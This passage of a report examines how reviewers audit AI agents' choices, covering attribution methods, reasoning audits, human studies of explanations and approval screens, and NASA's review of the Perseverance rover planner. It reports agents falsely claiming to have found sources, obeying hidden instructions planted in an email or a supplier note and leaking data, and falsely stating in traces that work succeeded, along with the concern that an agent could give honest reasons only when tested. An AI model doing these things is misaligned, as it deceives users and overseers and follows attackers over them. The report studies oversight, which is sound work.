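Qian and colleagues tried this on eight runs of agents based on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In one run, the user asked for a training manual based on a particular report. The agent couldn't find the report, but claimed to have found "alternative sources" and wrote the manual. The method traced the manual mainly to the user's own request, which had described the report's findings in some detail. This showed that the claim about sources was false, and was more convincing evidence than questioning the agent could have provided.

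Five people marked the sentences most likely to have contributed to each action, and the researchers kept only those that all five had marked. The method ranked one of these sentences first 94% of the time, compared with 81% for a simpler method that only deletes sentences. But the annotators didn't know the true causes, so this score measures how well the method agrees with human judgment, which Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. A sentence that looked irrelevant to the annotators could still have influenced the model, and the test would count ranking it first as an error.

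One of the eight cases comes closer to a test with a known cause. The agent read an email in which the researchers had hidden an instruction to ignore earlier orders, and it then leaked private data. The method picked out the hidden instruction. A few dozen cases like this, with different planted causes, would be more persuasive than a larger panel of annotators.

The method has other limits. It can only credit text in the history, so it will miss a habit the model acquired in training, the closest equivalent to the drone's firmware rule. The order of events also affects the gains, so if two messages contain the same warning, the first may get nearly all the credit. The agent's earlier reasoning counts as a component too, so a rationalisation written just before the action could receive a high score even if the choice began elsewhere. The reviewer also needs the model's probabilities for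 a given text, which a company that rents its model may not be able to get.

### Checking the reasoning before the action

A different approach is to inspect the reasoning while there is still time to change it. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Before You Commit*, propose a procedure called SAVER, in which a language model audits its own reasoning:

1. The model writes four versions of its reasoning, each in a different style. One might start from assumptions, for example, and another from evidence.
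2. A program selects two versions that differ in structure, so that they are less likely to share the same mistake.
3. The model checks each step for six kinds of fault, such as a missing assumption, a contradiction or a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support. For each fault, it records the step and what would count as a repair.
4. It rewrites only the faulty steps and checks again, for up to ten rounds.
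5. The agent acts on the version with the best balance of quality and remaining faults.

In one example, the question was how many people an arena could seat. In one version of the reasoning, the agent estimated 3,500 to 4,000 and settled on 3,700. The audit flagged this as a guess, and the repair replaced it with a figure from a source the agent could cite.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, Llama-3.1-8B's reasoning averaged 1.98 faults with ordinary step-by-step prompting and 0.37 with SAVER. The share of answers with no detected faults rose from 24.9% to 81.4%. However, Yuan and colleagues counted the faults with the same auditing procedure that SAVER uses to remove them, which favours SAVER in the comparison. Both counts would also miss any fault that the procedure can't detect.

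Without the repair step, the reasoning had 1.56 faults on average, but 44.0% of the answers were exactly right, compared with 43.7% for the full system. The repairs greatly reduced the number of measured faults but didn't improve the answers, possibly because many of the faults were in steps the answer didn't depend on. If so, the repaired text would be a tidier justification of an answer the model would have given anyway.

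Yuan and colleagues call reasoning "faithful" when the available evidence supports each step, so SAVER checks whether an agent's reasoning is justified, not whether it caused the action. This check is still useful before an irreversible action, because a cancellation based on an unsupported assumption is a bad idea whatever caused it. In the Sophia Silva request, it should flag the assumption that only one reservation matches. But the published tests cover only question answering and fact-checking, where mistakes don't delete anything, and the extra rounds take time and computing power.

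### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could test whether stated reasons can serve as audit evidence by treating each one as a prediction. "I cancelled it because only one reservation matched" implies that the agent would not have cancelled if two had matched. Zhao and colleagues' results show how such a prediction can fail. Eighteen of the older agents reliably acted when one record matched, in 97% of runs. They still acted in 65% of runs when the search counted a second record without listing it, and in 24% when it listed both. Seeing the second record affected these agents more than having evidence that it existed. If one of them had given the reason above, a reviewer would have had good grounds to doubt it.

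A full experiment would need agents that give reasons in a form that others can test, and tasks in which the researchers know some of the causes. It could run as follows:

1. Before each important action, the agent writes down the main alternative, the factor that decided between them and a change that would have reversed its choice. Software stores this statement before carrying out the action.
2. Engineers reset the environment, make the stated change and nothing else, and let the agent start again from the same point. They repeat this perhaps 20 times, because the same agent can choose differently from one run to the next, and compare the results with 20 unchanged runs. They also change a factor that the agent didn't mention.
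3. In some tasks, the researchers plant a cause, such as a misleading memory of an earlier success. They confirm that it changes the action by running the task with and without it, and then check whether the agent's reason mentions it.
4. A second model, which sees the log but not the agent's reasoning, writes a reason in the same form. Engineers test it in the same way.
5. In a separate set of runs, the agent gives its reason only after acting.

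The comparison with the second model is the most important. If its reasons predict the reruns as well as the agent's do, the agent's explanation gives no information beyond what is in the log, even if it sounds sensible. The planted causes are meant to catch a different failure, where the agent names a real factor but omits a more important one. The last step would show whether a reviewer loses anything by waiting to ask.

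By the same arithmetic as for the drone's test flights, the experiment would need about 300 planted causes, with no omissions, to show with 95% confidence that the agent omits such causes no more than 1% of the time. Researchers would also have to use current models and repeat at least part of the work after each major update, because Zhao and colleagues found large differences between older and newer models.

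If reasons written before the action predicted the reruns clearly better than the second model's, and rarely left out a planted cause, auditors could give them real weight in similar tasks. If they did no better, auditors should use them only as suggestions for what to test. A good result would also have to hold when the agent has something to hide, as it might after breaking a rule. An agent that could recognise the planted tasks might give accurate reasons only there, so the researchers would need to plant causes in tasks that look like its ordinary work.

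## Whether explanations help people catch wrong choices

A reviewer can read a perfectly accurate reason and still approve a bad action. Finding out whether explanations improve review takes experiments on people, and these experiments often merge four outcomes:

- **Liking:** the reviewer finds the explanation clear or satisfying.
- **Trust:** the reviewer believes that the agent generally acts well.
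- **Prediction:** the reviewer can tell what the agent will do in a new situation, such as a calm day with the drone's battery at 39%.
- **Detection:** the reviewer notices that a particular choice was wrong.

An audit depends on prediction and detection. Liking and trust affect whether people will use a system, but both can rise while detection falls.

Few researchers have measured whether explanations help reviewers catch an agent's wrong choices. Dorsch and Moll (2025) reviewed work from 2017 to 2025 on explaining reinforcement learning and found that researchers rarely measured whether people's decisions improved. In *Objective Metrics For Human-subjects Evaluation In Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that ratings of confidence or understanding show only users' opinions. They want researchers to measure behaviour as well, such as how well people debug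 an agent.

### Trust in agents that behaved correctly

Winikoff recruited 161 adults through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, to test his contrastive explanations. He excluded 30 who failed attention checks and 27 whose answers about trust were inconsistent, which left 104. Of these, 38 had never programmed and 28 had programmed only as a hobby.

Participants read three scenarios about a robot that makes pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group received full explanations of what the system did, another received contrastive ones, and a third received none. After each scenario, participants rated their trust in the system and said whether it had done what it should. At the end, everyone compared the two kinds of explanation for all six scenarios.

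| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Preference | Contrastive in two scenarios, full in two, no significant preference in two |
| Rated quality and level of detail | No significant difference between full and contrastive |
| Trust | Higher with contrastive than with full for both systems, but neither differed significantly from no explanation |
| Belief that the system acted correctly | Higher with contrastive than with full in two scenarios; lower with full than with no explanation in two others |

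Trust in the system differed by about half a point on a five-point scale between contrastive and full explanations. Participants also felt they understood the system better with contrastive explanations in one of the six scenarios. That is weak evidence, because six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one such result by chance about 26% of the time.

Full explanations did surprisingly badly. Winikoff suspects that a long or complicated explanation lowers people's confidence, and notes that Kaptein and colleagues also found people less likely to follow a system's recommendation when it came with an explanation. The contrastive explanations sometimes used the wrong alternative for comparison. In one scenario, the explanation compared flipping the pancake with a spatula to tossing it in the air, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Participants who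 had never thought of tossing it may have found this odd, and they preferred the full version. A system can avoid the problem by asking the reviewer which alternative, or foil, they have in mind.

For an auditor, the main limitation is that both systems behaved correctly throughout. Higher trust was therefore appropriate, but the experiment can't show whether trust would have fallen if the robot had ruined the pancake. If contrastive explanations raise trust whatever the agent does, they will make bad choices harder to catch.

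### Predicting an agent and assigning blame

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) tested two of the methods for explaining learned policies: bars that split the value of each action by type of reward, and saliency maps. Each participant saw one, both or neither. The researchers then scored how well each person understood how the agent worked. People who saw the reward bars scored significantly higher than those who didn't. People who saw saliency maps also scored somewhat higher, but that difference could have been chance (p = 0.086).

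A better mental model should help people predict an agent's actions, but this has to be tested separately. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people predicted the moves of an agent playing Pac-Man. Those who saw saliency maps were right 58.0% of the time and those who saw ordinary screenshots 56.5%, but the difference was not significant. This is consistent with Atrey and colleagues' doubts about saliency maps.

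People's preferences are an unreliable guide to which explanations work. Winikoff cites an evaluation by Amitai and colleagues in which the explanations people preferred were not consistently more effective. Ratings of understanding can also miss a benefit. According to Winikoff, Omeiza and colleagues compared contrastive explanations of a driverless car's actions with ordinary answers to "why?". The two groups understood the car about equally well, but those given contrastive explanations were significantly better at working out who was accountable for a collision or near miss. Accident investigators do similar work, so this result is more relevant to audit than ratings of trust are.

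In *VizXP*, Kumar, Vasileiou and colleagues (2022) presented corrections to a person's model of a planning task as either text or diagrams. People understood the diagrams better on average. However, the study measured understanding, and someone can understand an explanation without noticing that the plan is bad.

### Overreliance and the cost of checking

Overreliance means accepting an agent's choice when it is wrong. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. More recent experiments with language models suggest that a fluent argument can sway people even on subjects they know well. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that arguments written by a model changed how plausible people rated an answer, even though the questions needed only everyday common sense.

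Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who could follow an explanation but could not check the answer themselves. They gave five groups of 25 high-school graduates eight hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, each with an AI's answer. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a small bonus for every correct judgement. The table's percentages of wrong answers accepted are calculated from the precision and recall reported in the paper.

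| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures support a weaker claim. People who saw the full reasoning judged just as accurately overall, mainly because they accepted more of the right answers. People who saw the two-sided explanation accepted the smallest share of wrong answers, which would matter most to a reviewer of risky actions. But each group made fewer than 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a fall from 53% to 47% could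 easily be chance. None of the explanations made people good at the task, which is unsurprising because they had no way to check the answers.

Missing information is especially hard to notice. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) gave people chains of reasoning that contained errors. The more people agreed with and trusted the model, the fewer errors they detected. They were also poor at noticing missing steps.

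One remedy is to make people think before they see the AI's advice, for instance by asking for their own decision first. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that such measures, which they call cognitive forcing functions, reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company that chose its review screen by user satisfaction would probably reject those designs.

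A different remedy is to make checking easier. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain from it. In their experiments, people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI, and explanations reduced overreliance when they made the AI's answer easier to check. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue more generally that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that most explanations don't. For example, a person can see in seconds whether a line drawn through a maze is a working route, but can't tell that from a list of the features that most influenced the AI's choice, even if the list is accurate.

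The trade-off is easy to put in numbers. If *p* is the reviewer's estimate of the probability that a choice is wrong, *L* the loss from accepting a wrong choice and *c* the cost of a check that always finds the error, checking is worthwhile when

*pL* > *c*

Suppose 2% of an agent's choices are wrong and each wrong one takes 50 minutes to fix. A check is worth doing only if it takes less than a minute. Reading a long log takes longer, so a sensible reviewer will skip it. Rerunning the drone's choice with the risk set to 3% might take ten seconds. This is a practical argument for explanations that include a change that would have reversed the choice, because they tell the reviewer which quick check to run.

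### Approving an action before it happens

Many language-model agents ask a person for permission before they do something consequential. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking, since approving each action can mean answering hundreds of prompts in one session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, usually because it showed a command without its effects. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews and a survey, reports that how closely software practitioners watch an agent depends on an action's scope, its risk and whether they can undo it, as well as on how much time they have and how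 tired they are.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to an auditor's question. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the tool, and the file name isn't suspicious. To see the problem, the reviewer has to connect the file with a step several actions earlier.

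Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 12 decisions each, half of them about actions that broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
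| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The fourth screen showed a written statement of the action's consequence, in this case that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give those rows to the auditor. The statement had links to the logged events that supported it, and the reviewer had to decide whether the action broke the instructions. An auditor would want this kind of explanation because it is based on recorded events, not on the agent's account of them.

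Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts, since a plain log was much better than a bare prompt. Arranging the facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the experiment leaves this open. After statistical adjustment, the difference from the plain log was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with either screen. One sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

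The statements on the fourth screen were always correct, but in practice some would be wrong. In a separate test, the software meant to find the violations caught 107 of 120. The researchers didn't test whether people would notice a wrong statement, and they call this a necessary next study.

The log and the consequence screen also made people reject more legitimate actions, which matters more when unsafe actions are rare. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are unsafe and people approve each kind at the rates in the table. Replacing the short description with the consequence screen would stop about three more unsafe actions and block about 58 more legitimate ones, or roughly 19 for each unsafe action stopped. It would also add nearly five hours of reviewing. That would be worthwhile if the unsafe action would leak a customer's records, but not if it would misfile a document. The real rates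 would probably differ, because people who almost never see an unsafe request may stop looking for one.

### Reviewing work the agent has finished

Other reviewers see the result first and then decide whether to accept it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of this kind, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The agent used a web browser to answer questions and produced a trace, a record of its steps with explanations and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. The final answer was wrong in 10 of 12 completed attempts. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, but only three participants noticed.

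In the second study, participants judged finished answers with the help of three different summaries. They recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that cited its evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary was used with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often did so because the process seemed sensible, and one commented that "the overall process looks quite reasonable". A sensible plan can still fail at one step, and a summary of the plan does not show the failure.

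Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built an interface around the list of requirements and assumptions and linked each item to the evidence in the trace. They compared this interface with the ordinary trace.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when people found an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

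People found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before. The checklist may be part of the reason, because the interface showed a green tick beside a requirement even when the agent's trace falsely stated that the agent had met it. The tick looks like the result of a check, but an auditor would have to treat it as the agent's claim.

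Programmers also miss errors while feeling confident. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people built short Python functions with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied checks did not catch. Participants fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

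In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the compulsory checks, but they examined something specific to the task's requirements in only 40 and produced evidence that could expose the fault in only 35. For example, one function had to add up a member's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Participants misread the evidence in five of the 35 cases where they had it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that some developers treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct.

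Dissanayake and colleagues' results suggest where an explanation could help, although they did not test explanations. Many participants failed because they didn't know what to test. An explanation such as "I added up the approved charges and ignored everything else" would have pointed them to refunds, unlike "I implemented the function according to the requirements."

A description of what code does is apparently not enough for people to catch mistakes reliably. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) reports a test of 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. Participants saw a function and an AI-written assertion, a line of code that checks whether the function's result has a required property, and had to decide whether the assertion was right. They recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49%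 of the incorrect ones, with about the same confidence in both cases.

In one example, the function returns the elements two lists share, without duplicates. The incorrect assertion fails if the first list contains a shared element twice. Only 10% of participants who saw that assertion spotted the mistake, while 92% of those who saw the correct one accepted it.

Some of the assertions came with an explanation in plain English. Before the study, Kaufman and Murali registered a prediction that explanations would help, but they found no significant improvement in people's judgments, even when the explanation matched the assertion exactly. People took about 20 seconds longer with an exact explanation than with none. When an explanation left out one of the assertion's conditions, people were less accurate than with an exact explanation and more confident than with no explanation.

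The exact explanations were faithful because they had the same meaning as the code, but they only restated the assertion, so the reader still had to work out whether it was right. In a follow-up study, ten developers talked through their reasoning. When they judged an assertion to be wrong, they had usually worked through an example that broke it (18 of 29 responses). An explanation that included such an example, or a program that searched for one, would do the hardest part of checking the assertion for them.

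*AgentStepper* (2026) offers some support for giving reviewers better evidence instead of more description. It presents a debugger that shows each step of a coding agent's run alongside the changes the agent made to the code. Twelve computer science students and doctoral candidates tried to find bugs in the programs that run such agents. They found the bug in 2 of 12 attempts with raw logs and in 6 of 10 with the debugger. In one case, a tool reported success although it had changed nothing. The log contained the success message, while the debugger showed that the code was unchanged.

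Only six people used logs and five used the debugger on these tasks. The debugger also added a one-sentence summary of each step, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the summaries from that of the recorded changes. On a different task, where people answered questions about what an agent had done, the median scores were almost equal (67% with the debugger and 64% with logs), so comprehension scores alone would suggest that the debugger made little difference.

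### How far lay participants can stand in for engineers

Whether a reader can check an explanation depends on who the reader is. The high-school graduates in Palod and colleagues' experiment could not verify a chemistry answer, so they could only judge how convincing the argument was. A chemist could check the same argument line by line. Winikoff's participants also could not inspect the pancake robot's program or run it again. Results from lay people on liking and trust are therefore weak evidence of how an engineer with logs, code and a simulator would respond to an explanation.

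Overreliance seems to carry over better to professionals, though the evidence on expertise is mixed. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that experience or skill in Python made people better judges of assertions. The technology employees in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies accepted wrong answers because the process looked sensible, as one would expect lay people to do, so it would be unwise to assume that professional reviewers are immune.

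An engineer who has worked with one planner for two years also knows its usual faults and has some idea of where to look. None of these experiments measured that advantage. The participants mostly worked with an unfamiliar agent or unfamiliar code for about an hour. But they also knew they were in a study, and faults were far more common than they would be at work.

How often faults occur may strongly affect how well people catch them. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people who had just seen the agent fail visibly fixed the next hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases. When a correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so the experiment needs repeating. But if one success is enough to make people relax, a reviewer who sees a fault once a week will be much worse at catching faults than one who sees a fault in every second task.

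### A trial with professional reviewers

To find out whether reasons improve an audit, researchers would need to plant faults in an agent's choices and ask the engineers who normally review such choices to find them. The faults should include wrong data, such as an out-of-date risk estimate, and hidden causes like the firmware rule. Every engineer would receive the same log. They would be assigned at random to one of four groups:

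| Group | What the engineers receive |
|---|---|
| 1 | The log only |
| 2 | The log and the reason the agent states in its own words |
| 3 | The log and a button that reruns the choice with one input changed |
| 4 | The log, the button and an auditable reason |

Comparing groups 1 and 2 would show whether the agent's own words help or mislead. Comparing groups 3 and 4 would show whether an auditable reason adds anything once people can run their own checks. Without group 3, a benefit from the button might look like a benefit from the explanation.

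The main result would be the share of planted faults that engineers detect and correctly identify. Engineers would have to say what was wrong, so they couldn't score well by rejecting everything. The researchers should also count the sound choices that engineers reject and record how long each review takes. Ratings of trust and satisfaction could go in an appendix.

Such a trial would have to be larger than most of those so far. Suppose engineers catch 40% of faults with a log alone, and an improvement to 55% would justify the cost of producing reasons. If all judgements were independent, each group would need to judge about 170 faulty choices to have an 80% chance of showing a difference of that size. But one engineer's judgements tend to resemble each other, which multiplies the number by

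1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of faulty choices per engineer and ρ is the correlation between judgements by the same person. With 10 faulty choices each and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9. Each group then needs about 320 judgements, or 33 engineers, which makes 132 engineers in all.

Faults should also be rare. If 5% of choices are faulty, an engineer has to review 200 to see 10 faults. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took 39 seconds per choice with a log, and at that rate the review would take a little over two hours. Realistic cases would take longer, and the researchers would have to spread them over several days of ordinary work.

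A few of the reasons given to groups 2 and 4 should be false, citing the planner's totals when the firmware rule made the choice. If engineers in group 2 catch fewer of these faults than those with only the log, the stated reason is harmful and should go behind a link that the reviewer opens after making a first judgement. If engineers in group 4 catch them by pressing the button, a false reason is much less dangerous, because it gives the reviewer a specific claim to refute.

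## How engineers audit the planner on the Perseverance rover

Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) review the autonomous planner's choices as part of their daily work, and they can rerun its decisions when something looks odd. The planner sets the timetable of Perseverance, which landed on Mars in February 2021. For its first two and a half years, the rover followed a fixed timetable from Earth, as earlier Mars rovers had. Operators padded that timetable because they couldn't predict exactly how long each activity would take. Activities on Curiosity, an older rover, took 28% less time on average than predicted (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020, *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*).

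Since 5 October 2023, operators have sent Perseverance a list of activities and constraints. Software on the rover decides when to carry out each activity, when to sleep, and when to warm up the motors and instruments. An engineer may find in the latest data that the rover filmed dust devils two hours earlier than planned or skipped an activity. The engineer then has to work out why.

### How the scheduler fills a day

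Each activity has a priority, an expected duration and a set of constraints, such as when it may start, what equipment it uses and which activities must come first. The scheduler takes the activity with the highest priority, finds when all its constraints hold, assigns it a time and goes on to the next. It doesn't look ahead, and it never moves an activity once it has placed it. Gaines (2025) explains in *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* that this greatly reduces computing time. A scheduling run takes six seconds on average, even though the rover's processor runs at 133 MHz and divides its time among about 90 tasks.

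The scheduler can leave out an activity even when there is room for it. Suppose a drive could start at 11:00 or 13:00, and a lower-priority photograph has to start at 11:00. If the scheduler puts the drive at 11:00, it drops the photograph, although starting the drive at 13:00 would have left room for both. The explanation "it did not fit" therefore means only that the activity did not fit around those already scheduled.

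The scheduler's placements are final only within a single run. It runs again when the rover wakes, when an activity fails or ends much earlier or later than expected, and at regular intervals. Reich and Chien (2025), in *Trusted Autonomy on Mars*, report between 5 and 55 runs per Martian day, or sol, with a mean of about 16. Between runs, a separate program, the plan controller, checks about once a second whether it can start the next activity early or has to delay it.

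Engineers can predict much of the rover's behaviour from a few general rules. The planner does not optimise start times to save energy, but Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering*, warn that operators may expect it to. They recommend training operators to expect that, nine times out of ten, an activity will start as early as its constraints allow.

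### Why an activity did not fit

Before operators send a plan to Mars, they run it through Copilot, a scheduler on Earth with the same core algorithm as the rover's scheduler (Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues, 2021, *Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*). A companion program, Crosscheck, displays Copilot's work step by step and shows why an activity is missing from the schedule. Agrawal and colleagues focused on missing activities because an operator who sees an activity at the wrong time can generally tell which constraint the plan lacked.

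In this invented example, the rover has to photograph a patch of rock after grinding it flat. The photograph takes 30 minutes and must start between 11:00 and 13:00, when the light is good. Eight other activities have a higher priority. The third is the grinding, which ends at 12:15. The sixth is a camera survey, which occupies the rover's mast from 12:15 to 13:30. The photograph also needs the mast, so Copilot can't schedule it.

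Crosscheck begins by looking for the earliest step at which the photograph no longer fits. It uses a binary search, which halves the range of possible steps each time:

1. It schedules the first four activities and then the photograph. The photograph fits, so the problem arises later.
2. It schedules the first six and then the photograph, which no longer fits.
3. It schedules the first five and then the photograph, which fits. The sixth activity, the survey, must have taken the last suitable time.

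The operator can now ignore the seventh and eighth activities, because changing them would not make room for the photograph. With a hundred activities, the search would need only about seven runs.

A binary search reliably finds the earliest step at which an activity fails to fit only if adding more activities can't make it fit again. Some additions can, because they supply something the activity needs. Crosscheck therefore ignores a constraint such as "after the grinding" until the trial schedule includes every higher-priority activity that could satisfy it. Heating might be another exception. Reich and Chien note that activities can save energy by sharing heating, so adding one activity could in principle leave enough energy for another. The search might then report a later failing step instead of the earliest.

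Crosscheck next looks for the constraints responsible. For each constraint, it works out which start times would satisfy it throughout the activity. It then checks the constraints singly, in pairs, in threes, and so on, until it finds a set that no start time satisfies.

| Constraints | Possible start times |
|---|---|
| Good light | 11:00 to 13:00 |
| Mast free for 30 minutes | Up to 11:45, or from 13:30 |
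| Grinding finished | From 12:15 |
| Light and mast | 11:00 to 11:45 |
| Light and grinding | 12:15 to 13:00 |
| Mast and grinding | From 13:30 |
| All three | None |

These three constraints are a minimal conflicting set, meaning they can't all hold, but removing any one leaves a time for the photograph. Sarwar's irreducible infeasible sets are the same idea. It takes all three constraints to produce the conflict only because the mast is free in two separate periods. If each constraint allowed a single unbroken interval and every pair of intervals overlapped, all three would share a start time.

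Checking every combination could take a long time, since the number of combinations doubles with each extra constraint. But Agrawal and colleagues never found a conflict involving more than three constraints in realistic plans, and Crosscheck compares only seven types of constraint at this stage, which gives 63 combinations of up to three. Because the search stops at the smallest conflict, the operator may not see a larger one until after fixing the first.

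The operator then decides which constraint to relax. In the example, relaxing any one of them by half an hour is enough. The photograph could start at 13:30, the survey could wait until 12:45, or the grinding could finish by 11:45. Crosscheck shows the start times the operator needs to work this out, but in 2020 Agrawal and colleagues still listed explicit suggestions as future work. A good suggestion would have to account for which constraints people can change. In one case, an activity's start times clashed with the rover's radio contacts, and Agrawal and colleagues judged that operators could widen the range of start times more easily than change the radio restriction.

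### When the rover runs short of energy

An activity can satisfy all these constraints and still fail because the rover lacks energy or cannot warm up an instrument in time. A few constraints may not explain an energy shortage, because every earlier activity used some of the battery. Crosscheck instead lists the activities up to a chosen moment in order of energy use. In one example, warming the drive motors had used about 836,000 joules and warming the arm about 583,000, while the last activity on the list had used 600. The operator can see at once that moving the small activities would not help.

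The list can also mislead. If the battery was full at noon, the rover's morning activities cannot have caused an afternoon shortage, but the 2020 version still listed them. Agrawal and colleagues planned to correct this.

During weekly test sessions, operators could usually tell what to change from Crosscheck's short notes alone. Some found terms such as "valid intervals" unfamiliar, and they had to know that the scheduler works in priority order to fully understand the display. The results are encouraging, but Agrawal and colleagues were reporting on their own tool and did not measure how often operators diagnosed a failure correctly.

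### How the simulated day differs from the real one

Operators also simulate the plan before they send it. Connell, Reich and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software*, describe a simulator built from modules of the real flight software. It still differs from the rover in three ways:

- **Timing:** activities last a different time in the simulation than on Mars, so the scheduler runs again at different moments.
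- **Energy:** the simulator relies on a predicted battery charge.
- **Temperature:** all its temperatures are predictions, while the rover adjusts its heating to measured ones.

An explanation from Copilot or the simulator describes what the scheduler would do if the predictions were right. The energy predictions are often too pessimistic. Operators can mark an activity as optional. The rover then carries it out only if it has the time and energy, and the power model on Earth leaves it out of its calculations. Hazelrig and colleagues found that optional activities tended to go ahead even when that model would have predicted too little energy for them. Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, reports an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, which found that the rover completed 96% of optional activities. An explanation of "not enough energy" can therefore accurately describe Copilot's decision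 but poorly predict what the rover will do.

The JPL team first intended to simulate many possible versions of each day and guard against the bad ones, but they now simulate the most likely version and deal with problems as they occur. Hazelrig and colleagues argue that this is usually enough because the operators' rules limit what can happen. For instance, most cameras work only in daylight, and operators don't write plans in which the rover might drive or drill depending on events.

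### Reconstructing a decision made on Mars

A full log of every scheduling step would take up too much of the radio link to Earth. The rover instead sends a compact record called PlanSummary, from which engineers can recover the details:

1. PlanSummary gives the whole schedule, the status of each activity, and the conditions at the start and end.
2. On Earth, a program called test_gen loads the starting conditions and runs the rover's scheduling code again.
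3. The rerun produces a full trace of the scheduling steps. It also rebuilds the scheduler's forecasts of energy, peak power and equipment use.
4. Another program makes a copy of the operators' plan with the times changed to match the rover's latest schedule, so that engineers can see what moved.

The trace is a decision record in the strict sense, since engineers can reconstruct the choice from it. It is also much stronger evidence than a stated reason, because it comes from running the code that made the choice. To test a suspected cause, such as a low battery reading, a tool of this kind could rerun the code with only that input changed.

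Auditing the planner by rerunning it requires a complete record of the inputs, the same version of the code, and a computer that gives the same result each time. Perseverance has had a problem with the last of these, though not in the planner. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that works out the rover's position on a secondary processor, which lacks protection against radiation. Engineers noticed that runs with identical inputs gave slightly different positions, less than a millimetre apart. They traced the differences to failing memory and found at least 46 unreliable bits. The rover now runs the program more than once and accepts an answer only if two runs agree, normally to within 10 centimetres. If a rerun of the planner did not match the original record, that would similarly be a warning that the record is incomplete or that something is broken.

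Engineers can't find a wrong number in a heating table by rerunning the scheduling code, because the rerun uses the same table. A rerun also covers only the scheduling code. The plan controller can shift activities between runs of that code, so engineers presumably need other data to explain those shifts.

### What the tests and flights found

JPL began a formal test campaign in October 2021, two years before the planner went into use. Reich and Chien report 182 test cases, which led to 59 problem reports. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) describes how engineers wrote down the result they expected before running a test. In one test, activity C required A to succeed and B to finish. The engineers forced A to fail, and the next schedule dropped C as expected. It kept two later activities because each needed the one before it to have either finished or never been scheduled.

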